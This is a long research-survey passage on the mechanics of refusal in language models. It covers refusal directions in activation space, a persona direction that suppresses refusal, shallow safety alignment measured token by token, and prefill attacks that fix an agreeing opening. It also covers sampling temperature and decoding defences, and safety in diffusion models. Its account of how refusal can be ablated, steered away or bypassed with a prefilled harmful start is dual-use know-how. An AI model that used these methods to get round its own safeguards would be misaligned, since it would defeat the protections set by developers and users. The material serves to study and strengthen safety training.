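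When the researchers added each direction separately, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The style of refusal varied with the direction. Directions from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and some of those from safety refusals produced moral disapproval.

The researchers describe this as a single control shared by all the directions. The percentages alone don't prove it, because when the model refuses nearly every prompt, any difference between the directions is hidden. They did find a similar trade-off at lower strengths, though the directions for refusals unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. Overlap between the directions may explain much of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the state 100 units along one also moves it 50 units along the other.

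Removing the directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal turned at most 14.1% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1% of them. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. It showed that the different kinds of refusal share a small core of features, and that a larger set of features is tied to particular styles or subjects.

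A model evidently doesn't have to recognise harm to refuse. The most telling evidence comes from refusals unrelated to harm. Adding a direction computed from incomplete questions made Gemma refuse almost everything, even though that direction contains little or no contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

Wollschläger and colleagues reached the idea of several refusal directions by another route. Instead of averaging states, they started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until it met their requirements. Adding it had to make refusals of harmless prompts more likely. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones, while leaving its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged. They then searched for groups of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, …, bₙ in which every mixture

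λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

also controls refusal. Such a set forms a cone, and every line inside it is a working refusal direction. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed to have cones with more dimensions, so findings from small models may make refusal look simpler than it is in large ones.

The method depends on example answers about 30 tokens long, so it finds directions that control how an answer starts. To count the refusals that a direction induced, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for common refusal phrases, much as Arditi and colleagues had done.

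### Refusal signals that never reach the answer

A model might register harm, form a refusal signal and still not refuse, if something later in the network blocks the signal. Zhong and Li (2026) report an effect like this in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They derived a direction for a compliant persona by comparing a model's internal states under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the resulting answers were degenerate text, so the model often gave no help even when it didn't refuse.

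Zhong and Li tested where the persona acts by trying to restore refusal. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona was introduced, raised the refusal rate to only 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22, after the persona, raised it to 42.8%. This fits their view that the persona stops an existing refusal signal from reaching the answer.

They also removed the persona direction again at various layers, and the results need some care.

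| Layer at which Zhong and Li removed the persona direction | Refusal rate in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Not removed | 1.6% |
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% |
| 22 | 85.9% |
| 24 | 49.8% |

Removal at layer 18 could not work because the persona wasn't added until layer 20. Removal at layer 20 cancelled the addition within the same step. The layer 22 result is stronger evidence because the persona had already had two layers to take effect, and removing a random direction there left the refusal rate at 1.6%. Most of the persona's effect must therefore come after layer 22. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly, though its refusal rate initially fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

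The experiment shows that a strong artificial push late in the network can keep a refusal from appearing, but not whether ordinary role-play in a conversation does the same. Zhong and Li detected refusals by looking for phrases in the first 500 characters, and their two measures of harmful content sometimes gave very different results. After they added the refusal direction early, one classifier labelled 98.1% of Llama's answers unsafe, while StrongREJECT counted only 0.8% as successful attacks. Such figures make it hard to tell how much the model withheld.

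### How much of its judgement a model uses

A model can tell more about right and wrong than whether something is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of this moral knowledge affects refusal, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training.

The main experiment used activation patching on 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite judgements. Reblitz-Richardson first copied the model's whole internal state from one request in each pair to the other and measured how far this moved the signals for refusal and for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the state along a few directions associated with moral content, and gradually added more of these directions. The table shows the share of the full effect that each partial copy reproduced.

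| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The judgement moved more as the copy included more moral content, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any of the larger sets. So in OLMo, refusal appears to depend on a signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about morality. The sample is small, however. A related comparison of how much the moral directions contributed to each effect gave a difference of 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

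Refusal and moral judgement are more entangled in Llama-3.1-8B than in OLMo. Removing the refusal direction from Llama lowered its accuracy in moral judgement from 75% to about 60%, whereas removing it from OLMo ended refusals but barely changed judgement. In Llama, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while harmfulness alone reproduced only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. The results for Qwen were too uncertain to show how entangled the two are in that model.

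OLMo's checkpoints also suggest that the model learns to recognise harm first, and that refusal training then connects this recognition to refusing. Its moral representations formed while it was still a base model, and later training rotated them without rebuilding them. The base model's closest match to a refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, so later training must have built most of the latter. An exploratory report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model a little, and that directions from later training steered it much more.

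### What a low cosine can show

Several of these findings rest partly on two directions being almost perpendicular. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, withdrew a conclusion based on such a measurement. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound harmful, the cosine between a direction for harmful content and a direction for refusing was about 0.1 in the deeper layers. Kwon had taken this to mean that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm.

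A further experiment varied harm and alarming words independently, with 120 requests in each of four groups. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words and 8% of those that didn't. Harm and refusal had therefore differed on XSTest mostly because the model refused harmless requests containing alarming words. The supposed refusal direction partly reflected those words, which lowered the cosine. Kwon now thinks harm is the main driver of refusal.

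Kwon next looked for a refusal direction that did not depend on harm or wording. Kwon made the model begin every answer with the same mildly cooperative opening, after which it refused 41 harmful requests and helped with 29. The direction separating these groups was almost exactly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine of 0.06, but it was hardly better at predicting refusals. Its AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.640 for harmfulness, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Steering with the new direction restored no refusals. A probe using the whole internal state reached about 0.85, so the information about the decision was present but spread over many directions. These figures are rough because they come from only 70 requests.

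Perpendicular directions can predict the same thing equally well, so the angle between two directions doesn't show whether their signals rise and fall together. Suppose three requests put a model in the states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The two axes are at right angles, but each request has the same score on both.

Wollschläger and colleagues object that perpendicular directions can still affect each other when researchers change one of them. This applies directly to the measurements in *HARC*, where harmfulness and refusal shared an axis at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Changing the shared axis at layer 12 could alter both later signals, even though they look separate by layer 27. The model might compute both from one earlier judgement. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports perpendicular refusal directions for two categories of harm, but says it can't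 yet prove that the two have distinct causes.

Models refuse a harmless request when steering adds the harmfulness signal to their internal representation of it. This suggests that harmfulness and refusal would fail the stricter test of representational independence, at least in the direction from harmfulness to refusal.

### Recognition, refusal and withholding

Recognising harm and refusing are distinct but not independent. Models can register a request as harmful and still accept it, and they can refuse harmless requests. In the judgement-flipping test, the harm and refusal directions had opposite effects. But a signal of harm normally leads to refusal, and in some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, removing refusal also disturbs judgement. Most plausibly, recognition feeds into refusal, and other influences can interrupt that connection. A model that helps with something it should have refused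 has therefore not always failed to notice the harm.

These experiments don't distinguish between producing a refusal phrase and withholding the content. In the heron reply, the recognition and refusal signals could both have been strong even as the model gave the word away. Most tests that add a refusal direction would miss such a leak, because they count any reply containing a refusal phrase as a refusal. A signal separate from recognition does help determine whether the model declines, but these experiments don't show how far into the reply its influence lasts.

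## Why refusal training changes mostly the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from, one token at a time, and found that the two differ mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means training a model to refuse harmful requests. A shallowly aligned model has learned to start refusals, but further into an answer it predicts words much as its base model would.

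If refusal training changes mostly the first few words of a reply, a model trained this way withholds content mostly because text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to provide what was asked for. The model has little training to stop a reply that starts to turn from refusing to helping.

### Measuring the difference token by token

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's:

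KL = sum over all tokens of A × ln(A / B)

A is the probability that the aligned model assigns to a token, and B is the probability that the base model assigns to it. The KL divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "Sorry" and "Sure".

| Position | Aligned model (Sorry, Sure) | Base model (Sorry, Sure) | KL |
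|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Later word | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.005 |

For the first word, the sum is 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.20) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.80), or 1.354 − 0.208.

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a model whose safety training had been undone. At each position in an answer, they gave the instruction and the answer so far to both the aligned model and its base model, then computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

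A low value late in a harmful answer means that an aligned model that had got that far would continue it much as a model with no safety training would. The same value late in a refusal would not be concerning, because base models also tend to continue refusals as refusals.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate values for Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence was about 1.8 at the earliest positions and fell to about 0.5 towards the end of the first 19 tokens. The drop is large, but 0.5 isn't negligible. If a model with two possible next words moved from even odds to 95% for one of them, the divergence would be about 0.5, using natural logarithms.

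But KL divergence counts every change, including changes of style. Bach and colleagues compared a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned Llama 3 chat model and listed the tokens that were more probable under the base model. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Some of the differences may come from the change of version. Still, part of the divergence that remains late in an answer probably has nothing to do with safety.

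The early peak could reflect particular words as much as position, since nearly all refusals start with the same few words. To separate the two effects, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes the average divergence for each word and subtracts the divergence expected from the positions where that word appears.

### Why training would stop there

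The aligned models in the original study nearly always opened their refusals with the same few words. On the benchmark of 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Even a base model usually completes a refusal once it has such an opening, so training can get most of the benefit by making the opening likely.

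Supervised fine-tuning favours this shortcut because the first token of a refusal can account for most of the loss. For each token in an example answer, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose the example is "I can't share that." and the base model gives the first token a probability of 0.05 but each later token 0.95. The loss is 3.0 for the first token and 0.05 for each of the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, which is −0.95 for the first token and −0.05 for the others. The first token's gradient is therefore 19 times as large as that of any later token. Once the model has learned to start with "I", little loss remains in the example.

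Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model never writes the first token of a harmful answer but would certainly write the rest if that token were already there. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these two probabilities, so it is zero, and the model looks perfectly safe. The two models below have less extreme probabilities and are equally unlikely to write a given harmful answer.

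| Model | Probability of the harmful first token | Probability of the rest, given that token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 |
| Deeper | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.00095 |

A test that only counts harmful answers to direct requests can't distinguish these models. But once the harmful first token is in place, the shallow model finishes the answer 95% of the time and the deeper one 1.9% of the time.

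Training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun to help. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't naturally write ones that begin to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it almost never loses reward for what it would write after one.

Qi and colleagues also measured the loss and gradients at each token position while training an aligned model on harmful answers, which is the reverse of safety training. Both were largest over the first few tokens. That fits the explanation, though it isn't a direct measurement of how the model learned to refuse.

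### What the formal accounts prove

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn the point about later tokens into a theorem. They assume that after some position in every training answer, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. They also assume a limit, C, on how strongly the model's weights affect its scores for the next token. From this they derive, for every later position:

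size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < C × √(2ε)

If ε is 0.01, the gradient is less than 0.14 C, so training on those tokens barely changes the model. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. To extend the result from one training step to many, Lyu and colleagues also have to limit the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so the theorem applies to training that doesn't change the model much.

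They tested the main assumption on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They reasonably argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would work, and say the result supports a weaker version of the assumption. But the theorem's bound is barely informative at that level, because with ε at 0.5 it becomes C, a limit that holds for any model, however unsure it is of the next token. So the measurement supports the idea that later tokens are easier to predict, but the proof doesn't show that their gradients are small in these models.

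*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) starts from the harm in an answer rather than the predictability of its words. A scoring function rates the harm in each complete answer from 0 to 1. The expected harm at any point in the answer is the average score given the words so far. Young proves that the gradient at each position is a covariance between this expected harm and the direction the weights would have to move to make the chosen token more likely. Training therefore corrects a choice of word only to the extent that the choice changes the expected harm.

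With two possible words, the formula reduces to something simple. If the model picks the first word with probability p, the correction to that word's score is proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (expected harm after the first word − expected harm after the second)

Suppose an answer can open with "Sure", after which the expected harm is 0.90, or with "Sorry", after which it is 0.02. If the probability p of "Sure" is 0.5, the correction is 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22. Fifty words into a refusal, the expected harm might be 0.02 whichever of two words comes next, so the correction is zero. The same formula covers Qi and colleagues' point about rewards. Once training has cut the probability of "Sure" to 0.01, the correction at the opening falls to about 0.009, even though "Sure" is as harmful as before.

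Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which harm is settled, and proves that the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero beyond it. The proof treats the harm score as fixed and known, and the paper reports no experiments. How much the proof explains depends on whether harm is settled early.

If a model says "I can't share that" but might still add the code word, the expected harm changes at the point where the model either stops or goes on. The harm horizon then lies after the refusal phrase, and by Young's own formula training would produce a correction there. This requires the model to produce responses that refuse and then comply often enough during training to learn from them, and the scoring to mark them as harmful. A grader that rewards any answer opening with a refusal would in effect place the horizon at the end of the first sentence. Young acknowledges that a reward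 model may have a horizon of its own. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, makes this plausible by showing that what distinguishes the preferred answer in preference training data often lies in its early tokens.

Bach and colleagues offer a third explanation but don't prove it. They argue that early tokens influence everything after them, so many later terms of the loss help correct them, while the signal for late tokens weakens as it passes through longer chains of computation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same would be true when developers first train the base model, and base models learn to predict words late in a text very well.

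### What the model never practises

The accounts use different mathematics, but they all imply that the model gets little training for certain situations. The table lists the kinds of training text that would normally cover those situations.

| Text so far | Example answers | Preference pairs | The model's own answers in reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A refusal under way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
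| A harmful answer under way | No | Yes, as the rejected answer | Rarely, once the model refuses |
| A refusal that has begun to turn into help | No | Only if someone includes such answers | Rarely, unless the model already does this |

The argument that training never reaches the middle of a harmful answer applies less to DPO, because preference pairs contain harmful answers. But training on a rejected answer only makes that answer's continuation less likely. The rejected answer contains no example of stopping partway and refusing, so some developers now add such examples.

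Safety training covers refusals that turn into help even less. Suppose a model has written "I can't share that. Now, the code word is". Its safety training may have included thousands of refusals, but probably none that reached this point. The next word therefore depends largely on what the model learned as a base model, which makes "heron" likely. A longer refusal wouldn't necessarily help. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to abandon a harmful continuation wherever it begins, even after a long refusal.

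### How far the finding holds for recent models

The original pattern also appears in some newer measurements of models that don't write from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over many steps, in an order that can vary. *A2D* (2025) reports that in two of them, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models is high in the earliest steps and fades quickly, whatever the order. This counts against explanations that depend on a token's place in the sentence. It fits better with the view that the first tokens a model fills in, wherever they are, make the rest predictable.

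In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately moved the peak in divergence by training models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "refuse", and only then a reply. The divergence between the trained model and an untrained one using the same format was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. Training changed the model most where it decided what to do, as Young's account would suggest. In ordinary chat models the decision usually comes in the first words, so the change shows up there.

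Other results show that training can also affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to retrain versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that no longer had their safety training. They then measured how much less likely each token in 200 unsafe answers had become. Even with standard DPO, the log-probability of tokens at positions 20 to 100 fell by 3.3 on average, making a typical token about 27 times less likely. When they ordered the training pairs from easy to hard and trained in stages, the drop was 9.0, a factor of about 8,000. A 27-fold drop is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Lyu and colleagues' theorem for DPO, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions probably fails in this setting.

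A model can give the same advice in other words even after training has made particular words less likely. When Kumar and colleagues fixed the start of the answer, their models still gave harmful answers to between 34% and 60% of requests after standard DPO, and to between 15% and 29% after the staged method.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a safety training method for models that reason before they answer, reports that divergence stays high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data, so the method probably didn't just change the model's style everywhere. But Young argues that late divergence doesn't prove deep alignment. A model uses the same weights at every position, so changing them to fix the opening also shifts later predictions, in ways that may have nothing to do with harm. Young suggests also measuring how likely the model is to return to refusing after a harmful start.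 If divergence is high but the model is no more likely to recover than its base model, the late changes aren't making it safer.

Behavioural tests like this can also be run on models whose base versions aren't public. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss refused nearly all harmful requests, but fewer than 10% once 25 tokens of a harmful answer were in place. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens. They detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. In the largest evaluation of this kind, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models and found none fully robust to a prefilled opening.

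The finding therefore still describes what usual training produces, although training can be made to change more than the first few words. The KL evidence comes mostly from open models of around eight billion parameters or fewer, so it is weaker evidence about the internal workings of the largest current systems.

### Shallow behaviour and shallow knowledge

KL divergence compares what two models would write, so it can't show whether a model that continues a harmful answer has detected the harm. Chua and colleagues' measurements suggested that it often has, since the model's internal state moved along the harmfulness direction as it wrote.

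Zhang and colleagues took harmful and harmless conversations, cut off the answer at various points up to 500 tokens in, and inserted the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A probe on the model's state at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds became easier to separate at those tokens as the answer grew longer.

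A probe on the last token the model had written did consistently worse than one on the formatting tokens. This difference may explain how a model can represent the information without using it. Zhao and colleagues' work suggested that refusal forms at these formatting tokens, and the model's state there combines evidence from all the preceding text. No such tokens appear in the middle of an ordinary answer, where the state at each new word mostly serves to predict the next one.

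Once a harmful answer is 500 tokens long, almost any competent reader could detect the harm. The probe's high accuracy at the inserted tokens therefore shows that the model can detect the harm when prompted to assess it, but doesn't show that it was doing so while writing. Like Chua and colleagues' harmfulness direction, the probe may also track the subject of the conversation, since it learned only to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones.

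## How random word choice affects a refusal

Whether a shallowly aligned model refuses depends heavily on its opening words, which are partly random. The software running the model converts the model's scores for possible next tokens (logits) into probabilities, then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling). The same request can therefore get a refusal on one try and help on the next.

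### Temperature

Temperature, T, sets how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens:

probability of a token = exp(logit / T) / (sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens)

A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between tokens. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the top token every time, which is greedy decoding.

Suppose a reply can open only with "I can't" or "Sure", and the logit for "I can't" is 4 higher. At sampling temperature T, the probability of opening with "Sure" is then 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)).

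| Temperature | "I can't" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |

The model's scores are the same in every row. Each attempt at the same request is an independent draw, so a user who asked ten times would have a 17% chance of seeing "Sure" at least once at temperature 1 and a 72% chance at temperature 2.

Most software also discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling with a setting of 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the software applies the temperature before this step, "I can't" reaches 95% alone at temperature 1, so the model never opens with "Sure". At temperature 2, "I can't" falls below 95%, so "Sure" stays in the draw. With a setting of 0.8, "Sure" would drop out at both temperatures.

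In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A judge labelled each response as refusing, partially complying or complying. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label varied between seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding, used at temperature 0, should give the same response every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change a word. The judge also labelled some identical responses differently, which accounted for at least 9 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 label changes at temperature 0.

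More variation didn't mean more compliance. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, which Larsen suggests may be because the answers were less coherent. The variation was concentrated in borderline requests. Labels were unstable for 89% of requests involving copyright and for none of the 15 about self-harm. One would expect this if the refusing opening is only slightly more likely than other openings for some requests and far more likely for others.

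### How small risks add up

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of abandoning its refusal at each token. The chance that it is still refusing after 50 tokens is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so it would abandon the refusal about 39% of the time.

That calculation assumes that each token carries the same risk, whatever came before it. But after "I can't share", almost every natural continuation is still part of a refusal. The risk probably rises again at the end of the sentence, where the model can either stop or add "Now, the code word is". A model with a 10% risk at the first token and 0.1% at each of the next 49 would fail to produce a full 50-token refusal 14% of the time, usually because it never began one.

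Researchers can find where random word choice affects a refusal by cutting a response off at successive points and letting the model finish it several times from each. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does this with the reasoning that some models write before they answer, generating ten completions after each sentence. It uses requests chosen because the model refused after some pieces of reasoning and not after others, but nearly always did the same thing after any given one. For these requests, chance therefore mattered mostly during the reasoning, which may not be typical.

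### Refusals at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models: three from Alibaba's Qwen family, three versions of Google's Gemma 4, and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and recorded its greedy answer. They then drew ten samples per prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. When a model's greedy answer was a refusal, three classifiers voted on whether each sample for that prompt was still a refusal.

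At temperature 2, the models still refused coherently in 91.9% of samples on average, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. Some of the other samples were gibberish that didn't help the user. Each model had its own rule for discarding unlikely tokens, so these figures can't be used to rank the models fairly.

The failures came from a limited set of prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, 6.2% of samples on harmful prompts were coherent answers that didn't refuse. If every prompt carried that same risk, 47% would produce at least one such answer in ten samples. The measured share was 25%, though it was calculated over a slightly larger set that included some harmless prompts. Across the seven models, this share ranged from 14.5% to 38.2%.

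Temperature changed how Qwen2.5-7B refused much more than whether it refused:

| Response to harmful prompts refused greedily | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent answer that doesn't refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

A refusal therefore doesn't require the standard phrase. The table may overstate how well refusals survived, though. When three people labelled 50 of the responses, their majority disagreed with the classifiers on five, all of which the classifiers had labelled as refusals and most of the people had not.

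### A gate for refusals

Howard and colleagues preserve refusals by having the model begin every answer greedily and comparing its first tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, usually within a few tokens, the software discards it and samples a fresh answer at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the software returns the greedy refusal. At temperature 2, this method raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. On prompts the model didn't refuse, it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time, and at least 98.1% of those prompts still went to ordinary sampling.

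A faster version first applies a probe to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The probe predicted greedy refusals almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.992 for every model. So most of the information that determines a greedy refusal is present before the model writes anything, though a random draw can still change the outcome.

The gate checks only the opening of a reply. If the opening matches a refusal phrase, the software keeps the reply whatever comes next, so "I can't share that. Now, the code word is heron" would pass. The gate also does nothing about harmful requests that the model accepts under greedy decoding.

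Howard and colleagues collected labels that could measure this failure directly. They had two Claude models label each of 766 greedy refusals that the gate or its faster version had missed. The labels recorded how the response opened, where it first declined and whether it had given some of the requested content by then. They also recorded how much of the request the whole response fulfilled, from none to essentially all.

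Only 31 of the 8,512 greedy refusals agreed first and declined later, the reverse of refusing and then complying, and only two of those provided part of the content before declining. The label for how much of a request a response fulfilled would identify refusals that go on to help, but Howard and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Their sample would also miss most such refusals, because replies with a standard refusal opening pass the gate and so were never labelled. About a quarter of the gate's misses did open with an explicit refusal in unlisted words, and the fulfilment labels for those would be worth publishing.

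Howard and colleagues also examined features inside Qwen2.5-7B associated with refusal. One late-layer feature was active at 56% of the first four positions when a sample repeated the greedy opening, but at 26% when it used a different standard refusal opening. They interpret this difference as a weakening of refusal. The feature could equally be tracking particular words, since 87 of the 91 greedy refusals in this test began "I'm sorry, but I". They didn't test whether altering the feature changes what the model withholds.

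### What a change of decoding can reveal

Earlier decoding defences were designed to make the opening safer rather than preserve the model's own choice. SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens towards those of a second model with extra safety training. Howard and colleagues applied it to the first two tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. At temperature 2, the model refused 93% of the harmful prompts in their largest set, compared with 76% with the gate. But it answered only 34% of the harmless prompts in a smaller set, compared with 86% with the gate.

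Changing two tokens therefore reversed many whole responses. Because the prompt and the answering model's weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the opening words causally affect the rest of the answer.

When random word choice turns a refusal into compliance, the change is weak evidence about whether the refusal phrase and the withholding have separate controls. A complying opening changes both at once, so a model with one control could behave just like a model with two. In a better test, researchers could start the model a thousand times just after "I can't share that." at each of several temperatures and count how often it went on to write the withheld word, "heron". If the leaks rose with temperature, withholding would depend on the later draws even with the phrase held constant. Researchers would still need measurements inside the model to find out which internal signal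 the draws had overridden.

### Position or order of commitment

In an ordinary language model, the first token chosen is also the first token of the reply, so these experiments can't show whether the order of choice or the position in the reply matters. Diffusion language models separate the two because they can fill in a blank reply in any order. At each step they predict a token for every position but commit to only a few. In the usual scheme, committed tokens don't change, and the model fills in the rest around them. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) points out that such a model can commit to an answer before it writes the reasoning.

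In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a refusal phrase at different positions in a blank reply before two base models, LLaDA and Dream, began to fill it in. The table shows how often a classifier judged the resulting answers to harmful requests unsafe.

| Position of the refusal phrase | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Start of the reply | 7.7% | 10.9% |
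| One eighth of the way in | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| One quarter | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Half | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three quarters | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Position matters, but in LLaDA even a refusal phrase near the end halved the share of unsafe answers. The classifier may have been less likely to label any text containing a refusal as unsafe, which would exaggerate the effect.

An agreeing phrase had the opposite effect on the versions trained to refuse. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the reply opened with a refusal, then gave harmful content after the agreeing phrase further down. Unlike in ordinary cases of refusal then compliance, the agreeing phrase was already in place when the model wrote the refusal.

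Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, forced "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's reply at different points in a 64-step process. The earlier they inserted it, the more harmful answers it prevented. Position and order therefore both matter. The divergence measurements in *A2D*, which looked alike whatever the filling order, also support a role for the order in which the model commits to tokens.

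Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, reached a different conclusion about how a phrase's position matters. In their tests on LLaDA, a fixed phrase produced more harmful answers the later it appeared, and the model sometimes abandoned an opening refusal to fit a phrase in the middle. But they used agreeing phrases at the start and procedural ones, which introduce a next step, in the middle, so their result doesn't separate the effect of position from that of wording. Wang and colleagues used the same agreeing phrase at every position and found that it had less effect the later it appeared in the reply.

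The distinction may matter little in ordinary use. Xie and colleagues found that LLaDA fills in its replies in nearly left-to-right order for both harmless and harmful requests.

### Refusals that a diffusion model never commits

A diffusion model can also favour a refusal word for a while and then write something else. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal token was the top prediction somewhere near the start of the reply in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model wrote one in only 4.1%. In safe answers, the figures were 100% and 98%. The test for a refusal signal is generous, because a single such prediction is enough and the list of refusal tokens for Dream includes ordinary words such as "information" and "really".

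The proposed remedy commits the model to a refusal word once that word has remained a strong candidate for three steps. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% for Dream. Accuracy on maths problems and news classification barely changed, but neither task tests whether the model refuses more harmless requests that sound harmful.

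Randomness can even help a diffusion model refuse. Li and colleagues found that LLaDA became safer when it chose which positions to commit partly at random instead of by confidence, although its text got worse. Their full method, which also rewrites suspect passages, worked poorly on Dream in later tests. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, tested it against three kinds of adversarial prompt. On one benchmark, it cut the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 33.5% for LLaDA but raised it from 18.5% to 42.2% for Dream. Dream was safer than LLaDA without the method, so the added randomness may have displaced refusals that Dream would otherwise have committed.

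## Why a model complies when its first words are fixed to agree

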